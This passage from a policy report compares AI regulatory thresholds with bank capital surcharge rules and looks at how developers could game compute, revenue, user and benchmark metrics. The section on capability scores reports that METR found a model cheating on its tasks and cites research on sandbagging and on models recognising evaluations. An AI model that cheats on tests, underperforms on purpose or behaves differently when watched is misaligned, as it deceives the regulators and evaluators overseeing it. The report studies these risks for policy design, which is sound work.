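A developer can also choose whether to call a model new or an update of an old one. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a replacement from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer gives the old model more general training. The extra compute is below the threshold, but the total is above it. The executive order didn't make clear whether the later training counted. The AI Act uses cumulative compute, which should cover this case when one developer does all the work. But Erben and colleagues point out that developers now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Banks have no equivalent tactic, since a bank can't report its December balance sheet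 as a different bank's.

Banks just above a cutoff may cut their scores less because supervisors can override them. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold may likewise deter a developer whose last model was in the class from claiming that a stronger successor took less compute, because the drop would look odd. It would probably do less to deter a developer that has never had a model in the class. That developer is more like a bank just below a cutoff, and those banks cut their scores the most even though supervisors could override them too.

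A fixed threshold is also easier to aim at than a relative one, so a developer needs less of a safety margin than a bank does. The developer's main uncertainty is its own measurement of compute. Erben and colleagues compared two calculations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a simple formula that gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed one that gave 4.06 × 10^25. With the same percentage gap, a model at 9.5 × 10^24 on the simple formula would be just over the 10^25 threshold on the detailed one.

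Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, for example one set at a tenth of that run's compute. This would make the AI threshold more like a G-SIB score, because one developer's training run could change the duties of all the others. Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers might then time or shape their disclosures to move the threshold.

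### AI thresholds that do have a measurement date

Some AI rules use a number other than compute, and developers could window-dress a few of those numbers as banks do their balance sheets. California's $500 million revenue threshold is one example. A developer heading for $505 million in a year would have to delay only $5 million until January, which is less than four days of sales. Accounting rules limit this, because a firm normally books revenue when it delivers a service, regardless of when it sends the invoice. The developer would have to delay the service itself, for example by starting a large contract on 2 January.

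A developer also gains less than a bank does. Revenue is totalled over the year, so a developer can't lower it for just one day, and a fast-growing developer will usually cross the threshold the next year anyway. The bank evidence therefore supports a warning about sales close to the year-end, but doesn't show that developers would repeat the tactic every year.

User numbers would be easier to manipulate than training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, although a regulator can't measure users before release. The AI Act's criteria for designating models individually also include a model's reach. If a rule counted users on one known day, such as 31 December, a developer could suspend free accounts shortly before and restore them afterwards, or delay a launch in another country until January. The G-SIB score has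 the same weakness. Developers might respond less than banks do, because users who leave don't always come back, while a bank can usually find another counterparty for a repo.

If the Commission reviewed the compute threshold on a predictable schedule, providers could time their development around the reviews. Erben and colleagues warn of this, although they recommend two reviews a year. They also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A developer with a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that expected this change at the next review would have a good reason to postpone the release by a few months. Unlike a bank's year-end dip, which can recur every year, the postponement would help only once for each change in the threshold.

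### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI's list of 33 models ends in mid-2025, so the number is almost certainly higher now. Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions once. It also identified 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't confidently rule out. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the Claude figure speculative.

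*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the total number of models above each threshold at the end of each year. The ranges in the table are 90% prediction intervals.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
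| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They assumed the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The median for the end of 2024 was 23 models, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. This is a fairly weak test, because they had already set the size of the largest 2024 model to match the real one.

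The forecasts could be higher or lower than the number of models the AI Act will cover. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose models. But the data leave out models that weren't prominent enough for Epoch AI's database, and the forecasts don't account for companies that modify other developers' models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast for the American threshold, with about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is about 10 in its less ambitious scenario and about 80 in its more ambitious one. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

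A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover a steadier number of new models each year than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning estimate that each year from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 new models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. This would make a regulator's workload easier to plan, but a moving threshold also creates opportunities for strategic disclosure.

### Whether developers have gamed the thresholds so far

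Epoch AI's list estimates how much compute developers used but doesn't give their reasons, and Pistillo and Villalobos argue from hypothetical developers, so neither documents a developer deliberately keeping a model below a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that the threshold encourages providers to get their models under it without making them less dangerous. Her warning is an argument about incentives, and the same kind of argument about banks came well before the evidence of window-dressing.

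The list ends at about the time the European duties began in August 2025, so it mostly shows what developers did before they had to comply. It could serve as a baseline for a later comparison, as data from before 2016 did for banks.

That comparison would be much harder to make than the one for banks. Naylor and colleagues had up to 50 quarters of data for each of 70 banks, while a developer releases only a few large models. Suppose that 12 models would naturally land close to the threshold, six on each side, and that developers moved three of the upper six below it, leaving nine below and three above. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, at least nine would land below the threshold by chance about 7% of the time. A researcher using the usual 5% standard couldn't call the result significant, even though developers had moved half of the models that would have landed above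 the threshold.

This example also assumes that researchers know each model's true compute. Many developers don't publish enough information, so Epoch AI estimates some of its figures from a model's performance on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Both models were below the European threshold, but their estimates were above it. Errors this large could hide a cluster of models just under the threshold.

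A training compute figure just below the threshold does not by itself prove gaming. Meta reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP for its video generator Movie Gen. Without more evidence, that is no more suspicious than Mistral Large being slightly over.

Official data may not help much either. Banks with exposures above €200 billion take part in the G-SIB exercise even if their scores are far too low for designation, so researchers could compare banks on both sides of a cutoff. AI providers have to notify the European Commission only when a model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class. The Commission must also publish a list of models in the class, according to its *Article 52* page, but a model that fell just short of the condition wouldn't normally be on it.

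Investigations may produce better evidence. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's new enforcement powers let it demand information and documents, obtain access to models, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An internal document showing that a developer cut a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP because of the European duties would be direct evidence of motive, which the bank studies never had.

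## Choosing a metric that is hard to manipulate

Banks cut some parts of their balance sheets at year-end much more than others, because some are easier to adjust. When the Federal Reserve proposed changes to the American surcharge rules in March 2026, it had to decide which indicators a bank can adjust for a single day. A regulator choosing a metric for AI models faces a similar decision, because a developer will also cut whatever is easiest to cut.

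### How the Federal Reserve sorts bank indicators

Under the current American rules, a bank reports nine of its indicators as of 31 December. The Federal Reserve would replace them with averages of daily or monthly values. It chose daily values for the items that a bank can most easily manage on a reporting date, many of which traders can buy and sell quickly. The last column of the table shows how much the Federal Reserve expects averaging to change the combined score of the eight American G-SIBs, using end-2024 data and the scoring method closest to the Basel Committee's.

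| Indicator | Proposed measure | The Federal Reserve's reasoning | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value of derivatives traded off-exchange | Daily average | Easy to manage, and banks already keep daily data | +1.2% |
| Securities held for trading or sale | Daily average | Easy to manage, and banks already keep daily data | +0.8% |
| Assets and liabilities towards other financial firms | Mostly daily average | Easy to manage, and banks already track much of this daily | +0.3% |
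| Claims and liabilities across borders | Monthly average | Complex to report, as banks may have to trace guarantors and collateral by hand | +0.7% |
| Assets without an observable market price ("Level 3" assets) | Monthly average | Illiquid and hard to value | +0.2% |
| Securities outstanding | Monthly average | Depends largely on the bank's share price | −0.3% |
| Payments and underwriting | No change | Already totals for the year | None |

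Derivatives and tradeable securities account for 2.0 percentage points of the 2.6% overall change. This fits the earlier finding that derivatives fall more at year-end than other items. However, the estimates don't isolate window-dressing, because a yearly average also differs from a year-end figure when a bank grows or shrinks. The negative figure for securities outstanding probably reflects rising share prices during 2024.

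The Federal Reserve chose monthly values for some items because banks can't easily manipulate them, and for others because daily reports would be expensive. Level 3 assets and share price are in the first group. Cross-border loans are in the second, and banks may well be able to manipulate them. Cross-border items would add 0.7% to the combined score, more than twice as much as dealings with other financial firms. A drafter who copies this grouping therefore shouldn't assume that every monthly item is hard to manipulate.

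At the start of December 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete the rule. According to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), bankers and their lawyers no longer expected significant changes to the text.

### Four questions for any metric

The bank evidence suggests that a flow, which is totaled over a period, is harder to manipulate than a stock, which is measured at one moment. A bank can shrink its derivatives for one day, but to report a lower total of payments for the year it has to send fewer payments. It can still move a transaction from December to January, but then it gives up real business or at least delays it.

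A metric measured on a single date can still be hard to manipulate if the amount is hard to cut and then restore. Repos and Level 3 assets are both measured this way, but a bank can let an overnight repo lapse on 30 December and arrange another in January. If it sold Level 3 assets, it would struggle to find a buyer at a fair price and might struggle to buy them back.

Outside records of a metric also help, because they make a false report much riskier. Payment systems log the payments that banks send through them, and both parties to a derivative record it. American G-SIBs must also report or keep daily data on derivatives for other purposes, which gives supervisors a second set of figures to compare. Such records would not have stopped window-dressing, since the banks reported their year-end balances truthfully.

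A bank can lower one part of its American score without lowering the risk that part is meant to measure. The current rule measures a bank's reliance on short-term market funding by dividing that funding by the bank's risk-weighted assets and multiplying the result by 350. A bank with $300 billion of such funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 105 points. If it adds $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, this part of its score falls to 87.5, even though its short-term funding has not changed. The Federal Reserve proposes to drop the division and use the amount of funding itself.

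A metric that is hard to manipulate can still be a poor measure of the damage a bank's failure would do. A bank has little control over its share price on a given day, but when the price falls, the value of its securities outstanding falls too, even though the bank's failure would do no less damage.

### How the AI candidates compare

Annex XIII of the European AI Act lists criteria that the Commission considers when it designates a model individually. As Heim and Koessler summarise it, the list includes the number of parameters, the amount and quality of training data, training compute, the types of input and output, capabilities, and the numbers of business users and registered end users. The Annex also allows estimates of cost, training time or energy to stand in for compute. California's law already uses company revenue, and research spending would be another way to identify large developers.

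The table ranks the main candidate metrics by how well they resist manipulation. The ratings are judgements based on the four questions, because nobody has yet measured how developers respond to any of these thresholds.

| Metric | Stock or flow | Cheapest way to lower it | Who else has a record | Does lowering it lower the risk? | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Flow, totalled over the model's development | Move work out of the count | The cloud provider, unless the developer owns its chips | Mostly, if training methods stay the same | High |
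| Company revenue | Flow over a year | Delay sales until January | Auditors and customers | No | High |
| Development cost | Flow | Pay less for the same compute, or book the cost elsewhere | Suppliers and auditors | Not if the training is the same | Medium |
| Chip-hours | Flow | Use faster chips | The cloud provider, unless the developer owns its chips | Not if the chips do the same work | Medium |
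| Electricity | Flow | Use more efficient chips | The power supplier, for the whole site | Not if the chips do the same work | Medium |
| Research spending | Flow over a year | Book it under another heading | Auditors | Only if the research shrinks | Medium |
| Registered users | Stock | Delete dormant accounts | Few outsiders | Hardly, if the accounts were dormant | Low |
| Parameter count | Stock, fixed when the model is finished | Remove parameters that contribute little | Anyone who has the model | Hardly | Low |
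| Benchmark scores | Result on the day of the test | Let the model underperform | Independent testers, if the developer gives them access | No | Low |

Heim and Koessler offer a similar ranking, which they call a first pass. For difficulty of circumvention, they rate training compute high, parameter count medium, and capability tests low to medium. Their ranking differs from this one mainly on the number of users, which they rate high. That is reasonable for a count of daily users, because a developer that turns them away loses business, but much less convincing for a count of registered accounts.

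Chip-hours and electricity are poor substitutes for compute because both depend on the hardware. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, against 989 trillion for the newer H100. A developer that moved the same training run from A100s to H100s, with the same utilisation, would need about two-thirds fewer chip-hours. A threshold in chip-hours would therefore exempt larger models with each generation of chips, even if nobody tried to avoid it. A regulator can still use both figures to check a compute report, since a data centre can't do more arithmetic than its chips and power supply allow.

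One advantage of development cost is that suppliers' invoices record it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that a developer buying services from an outside company may not know how much compute the company used, but both sides know the price. The weakness is that the same training can cost different amounts. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A developer that belongs to a cloud company could also buy compute from its parent at a discount. If it gets a third off a run that would cost $12 million at market prices, it records only $8 million.

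What a developer includes in the cost makes an even larger difference. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. By their account, V3 learned partly from the outputs of a stronger DeepSeek model, and the figure excluded the cost of training that model. DeepSeek had no cost threshold to avoid, so this isn't gaming, but it shows how small a truthful figure can be under a narrow definition of cost.

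Developers can also trade cost against compute through their choice of data. Model-generated data takes a lot of compute but costs relatively little, while human-written data costs a lot and takes no compute. A developer could therefore design a project to look small on either measure. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties, so that a developer would have to stay under both to avoid them.

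Parameter count is easy to check but also easy to change. Developers can prune a finished model, removing parameters that contribute little, and keep most of its capabilities. They can also change the count through the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text, so it can have far more parameters than a dense model without being more capable. Heim and Koessler add that compute already captures most of the information a regulator would get from the parameter count, since training more parameters on the same data takes more compute.

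### Whether less compute means less risk

Compute ranks first in the table mainly because a developer that cuts it usually ends up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler argue that training with more compute reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, by amounts that researchers can forecast from past results. They also argue that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm, both because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and because more people will rely on them.

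The argument assumes that the developer keeps the same architecture and training algorithm. Heim and Koessler also accept that all three steps are imperfect. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and a small improvement in loss can come with a sudden jump in ability. The harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and recommend it only as a first filter, with capability tests used to decide which safeguards a model needs.

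The obvious objection to a compute threshold is that better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute. Heim and Koessler treat this as natural progress rather than avoidance. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Epoch AI, in a post written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, is less confident. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers have since added "reasoning training", which rewards a model for solving problems step by step and seems to produce much larger gains per FLOP.

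Epoch AI's main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI believes that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published the figures or confirmed that o1-high was based on GPT-4o, so this is a guess. Part of the gain also comes from o1-high spending longer on each answer, which uses inference compute instead of training compute.

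DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% at the start of reasoning training to 71% after 8,000 steps, and those steps used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

In principle, a developer could use this difference to get under a threshold. Suppose it plans to pre-train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It could instead use 9 × 10^24 for pre-training and 5 × 10^23 for reasoning training. The total of 9.5 × 10^24 would be below the European threshold, and the model would probably be better at mathematics and programming than the one originally planned.

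But a competitive developer would have included reasoning training in the first plan, because it makes the model better regardless of the law. Once a developer already uses the best methods it knows, it can't cut compute without losing capability. Two models with the same compute can still differ greatly in what they can do, so Epoch AI's evidence weakens the case for compute as a measure of risk more than it weakens the claim that compute is hard to game.

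The exception is compute that the rule doesn't count. Epoch AI mentions reward models, which are separate models that score the main model's answers during training. A developer can use a lot of compute on them to improve the main model while barely raising that model's own count. This gets around the threshold only if the counting rule excludes compute used on reward models, so a good metric can still fail if it is badly defined.

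Epoch AI also points out that models can improve after training. OpenAI's o3 model does substantially better when it can use tools, such as a programming environment or a web search. Giving it those tools takes no extra training, so a compute threshold can't capture the improvement. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators allow for such improvements by setting the threshold perhaps ten times lower than they otherwise would.

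One possible fix is to adjust for better algorithms by measuring "effective compute", the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. But "the same performance" is hard to define. If the regulator measures it with a benchmark, a developer can manipulate effective compute by manipulating the benchmark. Heim and Koessler find the idea promising for companies' internal use but advise regulators against it for now.

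Both sides want to use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. Epoch AI notes that developers allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. It also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute. The disagreement matters most for models some way below the top, where a small developer with good methods may match a larger one that used several times more compute.

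### Why capability scores are easy to dispute

Test results are a more direct measure of risk than compute, which is a reason to base a threshold on them. But they also depend heavily on the tester's decisions, as results from 2026 show.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". It gives the model tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon refers to human working time, not to how long the model can run. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it classed some of the model's attempts as cheating and had to decide how to score them.

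| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

A law that designated models with a horizon above 50 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under two of these treatments but not under METR's usual one. Its rank among other models also depends on the treatment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The interval for its usual method is also wide, so a developer could dispute designation under any threshold between 5 and 40 hours without disputing the scoring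 rule.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. As with o3, a model may do better with tools than without them. Suppose a law set its threshold at a score of 75% on some test, and a model scored 60% with standard software and 90% with software its developer had designed for it. A regulator worried about what customers can do with the model might prefer the higher score. The developer would argue for the lower one, and would have a good reason, since using the same software for every model makes companies easier to compare.

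Developers normally want high scores because these help sell models. A designation threshold would reverse this incentive. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer could choose tests on which its model does badly, or train the model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability it measures. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows that selective underperformance is technically feasible, but not that developers practise it.

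A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a test transcript as more test-like than an ordinary one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. A model that can recognise a test is able to behave differently during one, though it may not do so.

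Outside testers can reduce these problems only as far as their access allows. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. That makes the report a much weaker outside record than a customer's copy of an invoice. A regulator that can legally demand access, as the European Commission now can, would be in a better position, but it would still have to choose the tests, the software and the scoring rule.

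Another difficulty with capability tests is that a developer can't run them until it has a model to test, whereas it can estimate compute before training starts. Duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft, would therefore start too late if they depended on a test score.

A high capability score is still good evidence that a model can do something, provided testers have checked for cheating. A low score is weak evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used poor prompts or the model may have underperformed. Regulators can therefore use scores more safely to add models to the class than to remove them. The AI Act allows a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission should be cautious if that argument rests mainly on low scores in tests that the provider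 ran itself.

### Users, revenue and research spending

User counts and financial figures measure a company's reach or size, not what its model can do. Heim and Koessler expect the number of users to track the risk of accidents and, to some extent, misuse. But that number is a poor guide to the risk from a dangerous model that thieves steal before release.

How easily a user count can be manipulated depends on how a user is defined. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This number is measured at a point in time, and developers can change it without changing how many people rely on the model. They could delete accounts that nobody has used for a year, or sell through a cloud company so that many customers share one registered account. The wording doesn't make clear whether the Commission would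 count those customers separately.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, uses a metric that is harder to manipulate. Its strictest duties apply to platforms that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. Deleting dormant accounts doesn't change that figure. A platform would have to turn away active users for long enough to lower the average, which it can't do in one day. It can still argue about who counts as active.

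Revenue is hard to falsify because auditors and customers have their own records. A rule should count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, as California's does, so that a group can't stay below the threshold by dividing its sales between companies. But revenue is only weakly linked to risk. A well-funded laboratory could spend $1 billion on training and have almost no sales until it releases a product. It would be below a $500 million revenue threshold when a regulator would most want to know about the model.

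A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory. It would also avoid some disputes about which computations belong to which model, which Epoch AI considers an advantage of regulating organisations instead of models. But developers use the same chips and engineers for research and for serving customers, and they have some freedom in dividing the cost. It is easier for an auditor to confirm that a company spent $2 billion than to confirm that $900 million of it was research. A rule based on total spending on compute and staff would leave less room for dispute, but it would also cover companies that mostly serve customers.

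Inflation and economic growth also change which firms a threshold set in money captures. The method that currently sets the surcharge for all eight American G-SIBs multiplies dollar amounts by fixed numbers set in 2015. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the banks' combined score under this method rose by 18%, while their score under the method that compares them with other banks fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve attributes some of the gap to inflation and economic growth, and proposes to adjust the numbers each year for growth in the American economy. A fixed revenue threshold for AI developers would need a similar adjustment.

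A law that combines two metrics is harder to game if exceeding either threshold triggers its duties than if a developer must exceed both. California applies its strictest duties only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies, but a developer can avoid those duties by staying under whichever threshold is easier. If either were enough, as Casper and colleagues recommend for cost and compute, a developer would have to stay under both. The rule would then cover more companies that pose little risk, including some with high revenue and only modest models, so a legislator would have to decide whether that is worse than letting some risky developers avoid the duties.

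## Setting the size of the step and the measurement period

After choosing a metric, a regulator must decide when to measure it and how much should change for a firm that crosses the threshold. Bank regulators originally measured most indicators on a single day and set a large step in the capital charge at each bucket boundary. They are now averaging the indicators over the year and, in the United States, making the steps smaller. Both changes can be adapted to AI models, although copying the averaging exactly would backfire.

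### Averaging over the year

Suppose a bank holds €100 billion of derivatives for the first 245 trading days of the year and €80 billion for the last five. The table shows what it would report under four rules. The last column shows what it would report if it instead cut to €80 billion on the last trading day of every month.

| What the bank reports | Cut on the last five days of the year | Cut on the last day of each month |
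|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | €80 billion | €80 billion |
| Average of four quarter-end values | €95 billion | €80 billion |
| Average of twelve month-end values | €98.3 billion | €80 billion |
| Average of 250 daily values | €99.6 billion | €99.0 billion |

Any averaging removes most of the benefit of a single dip. But under a month-end average, the bank can still report €80 billion by dipping on twelve known dates. Under a daily average, those twelve dips lower the reported figure by only €1 billion. To report €95 billion, the bank would have to stay at €80 billion for about 63 trading days, a quarter of the year, so it really would be a smaller bank for much of the time.

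A bank loses some business with each dip, so it's uncertain how many would do it twelve times. But European banks already shrink their repos at the end of ordinary quarters, by about half as much as at year-end.

In its March 2024 consultation, the Basel Committee asked for views on quarter-end, month-end and daily averages and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. Besides inaccurate scores, the Committee was concerned that many banks withdrawing at once could disrupt financial markets, the trade site A-Team Insight reported. The Committee's amendments became final on 16 October 2026.

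The American proposal of March 2026 would apply the daily and monthly averages only to banks that are already G-SIBs. Other large banks would average the four quarter-end figures they already report. The Federal Reserve argues that G-SIBs have the strongest incentive to manage their numbers, because their scores set their capital requirements, and that they have better systems for reporting averages. Using quarter-end figures is reasonable for most other banks, but not for one that is about to be designated. That bank has a lot to lose by crossing the threshold, and it could stay below it by lowering its figures on four days a year.

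The choice of measurement period also depends on how long a low reading stays in effect. In the United States, a lower surcharge takes effect a year earlier than a higher one, to give banks time to plan and a chance to bring their scores back down. A bank's surcharge is therefore the lower of its two most recent calculations, and the Federal Reserve proposes to keep it that way. A bank with a low score every second year would never face the higher surcharge. With year-end data, it could get those low scores by shrinking for a few days every other December, whereas daily averages would require it to stay smaller throughout every other year, which would cost far more.

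Averaging costs banks money because they have to collect and check figures far more often. The Federal Reserve expects the extra cost to be modest for banks of this size, although it expects some to have to invest in staff and computer systems. In a joint letter, the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026), which both represent large banks, asked the regulator to average derivatives and most dealings with other financial firms using data collected no more often than monthly. They asked for cross-border items to be averaged using data collected no more often than quarterly, and for banks to identify their Level 3 assets no more often than quarterly.

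Using monthly figures would do little harm for Level 3 assets, which are hard to sell and buy back. The request is much harder to accept for derivatives, because banks cut them readily and already track them daily. If the monthly figures were month-end values, banks would know the twelve dates in advance.

### Making the steps smaller

A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra $5 billion of capital when it crosses a line between two Basel buckets, because the surcharge rises by 0.5 percentage points. The Federal Reserve proposes to divide the 100-point bands in its own scoring method into 20-point bands, with a surcharge that rises by 0.1 percentage points at each line. The same bank would need an extra $1 billion of capital when it crossed one of these lines.

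As a practical reason for the change, the Federal Reserve says it has seen banks' scores under the American method bunch just below the next threshold, most of all at year-end. The proposal gives no count, but bunching is what one would expect if banks aim to land just under a threshold. The American method also makes this easier because its numbers are fixed, so a bank doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do.

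The new bands would reduce what banks gain by clustering just below a threshold. The surcharge for a bank that scores 429 would rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, or $2 billion more capital on $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. The surcharge for a bank that scores 330 would fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, and it would stay the same for a bank in the middle of the old band.

Smaller steps leave the average value of a lower score unchanged. Take a bank that cuts its score by 20 points without regard to where the lines are. With 100-point bands, it has a one-in-five chance of crossing a line and saving $5 billion, so its expected saving is $1 billion. With 20-point bands, it always crosses exactly one line and saves $1 billion. Smaller steps do remove the chance to save $5 billion by cutting two or three points, but they also give every bank a small reason to trim its score, including those in the middle of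 what was a 100-point band.

Narrower bands therefore need to be combined with averaging, so that trimming for a few days is pointless. Averaging also has more effect when the bands are narrow. The Federal Reserve estimates that averaging would raise the eight G-SIBs' combined score under the American method by 2.2%, which is about 12 points for a bank with the average score of 557. That rise would seldom move a bank into a higher band if the bands were 100 points wide, but more often than not it would if they were 20 points wide.

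The proposal would still leave some banks facing surcharge steps of 0.5 percentage points. American G-SIBs also calculate a score under a method close to the Basel Committee's, and whichever score gives the higher surcharge applies. That method would keep its 100-point bands for international consistency. It does not currently determine the surcharge of any of the eight banks, but the Federal Reserve estimates that it would for two of them under the proposal.

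The step at designation also stays as it is. A newly designated American bank goes from no surcharge to at least 1%, which is $10 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, and possibly much more if its score under the American method is high. AI thresholds resemble this step more than the steps between buckets.

Smaller steps also make requirements less stable. The Federal Reserve chose 100-point bands in 2015 so that modest changes in a bank's business wouldn't usually change its surcharge. It now thinks the more frequent but smaller surcharge changes under 20-point bands would make capital planning easier.

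### Comments on the American proposal

Unlike the Basel Committee's text, the American rule was not yet final at the start of December 2026. EconoTimes reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected to complete it soon but gave no date. Portfolio reported that bank executives expected it to come with a wider revision of capital rules, which she hoped to finish by the end of the year.

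A rule adopted in December would take effect in mid-2027. Banks would not have to recalculate earlier quarters, so the 2027 averages would combine two quarter-end readings with two quarterly averages. A bank could still gain a little by shrinking at the end of March and June.

The proposal does much more than curb window-dressing. *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a memo by Federal Reserve staff, estimates that the surcharge changes would lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by 3.8%. Most of the reduction would come from changes to the fixed numbers in the American method and to its treatment of short-term funding. The total surcharge for the eight banks would fall by $23 billion, or 10%. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may become less resilient as a result.

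Lowering the fixed numbers would also weaken the incentive to game, but mainly by lowering the whole surcharge. The regulator would divide most of them by 1.2, so cutting a given amount of derivatives would take a sixth fewer points off a bank's score. The Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute want it to divide them by 1.91, to reflect the growth of the American economy since 2012. The same cut would then take off only slightly more than half as many points as it does now.

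Better Markets, a non-profit group on the other side of the debate, supports parts of the proposal and opposes others. It wants the Federal Reserve to address eight legal and procedural deficiencies in a separate notice before issuing any final rule. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) describes the group's lawsuit, which accuses Bowman of meeting the heads of Wall Street firms in secret to manipulate the new capital rules. In November the Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was premature while the rules were still pending.

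### Counting every related run

Training compute is a running total, so a regulator that averaged it or measured it year by year would let developers game it. A developer could run 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training from October to March, with half on each side of the new year, and neither year's total would exceed 10^25.

For AI models, the equivalent of averaging is to add up the compute from all related training runs, with no closing date. Suppose a developer releases a model after 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 3 × 10^24 over the following months. The model stays outside the class for good if the regulator counts only the compute used before release. If the regulator keeps counting, the model enters the class as soon as the total exceeds 10^25, and the developer gains only a few months. The EU counts compute cumulatively in this way.

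It also makes resetting the count expensive, because a developer would have to train a new model from the beginning and pay for all the compute again.

Open-ended counting also has drawbacks. The developer has to keep records of every run that contributes to a model for as long as it works on that model. A frequently updated model will eventually exceed the threshold. One that starts at 7 × 10^24 FLOP and receives 5 × 10^23 every month does so with its seventh update, even though that update may change very little. A developer that wants to avoid this might delay useful updates, including ones that make the model safer.

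The easiest way to game such a rule is to claim that a run is unrelated, for example by recording it as a research experiment or having another company in the group do it. How well the rule works therefore depends on how it defines a related run.

### Notification before the crossing

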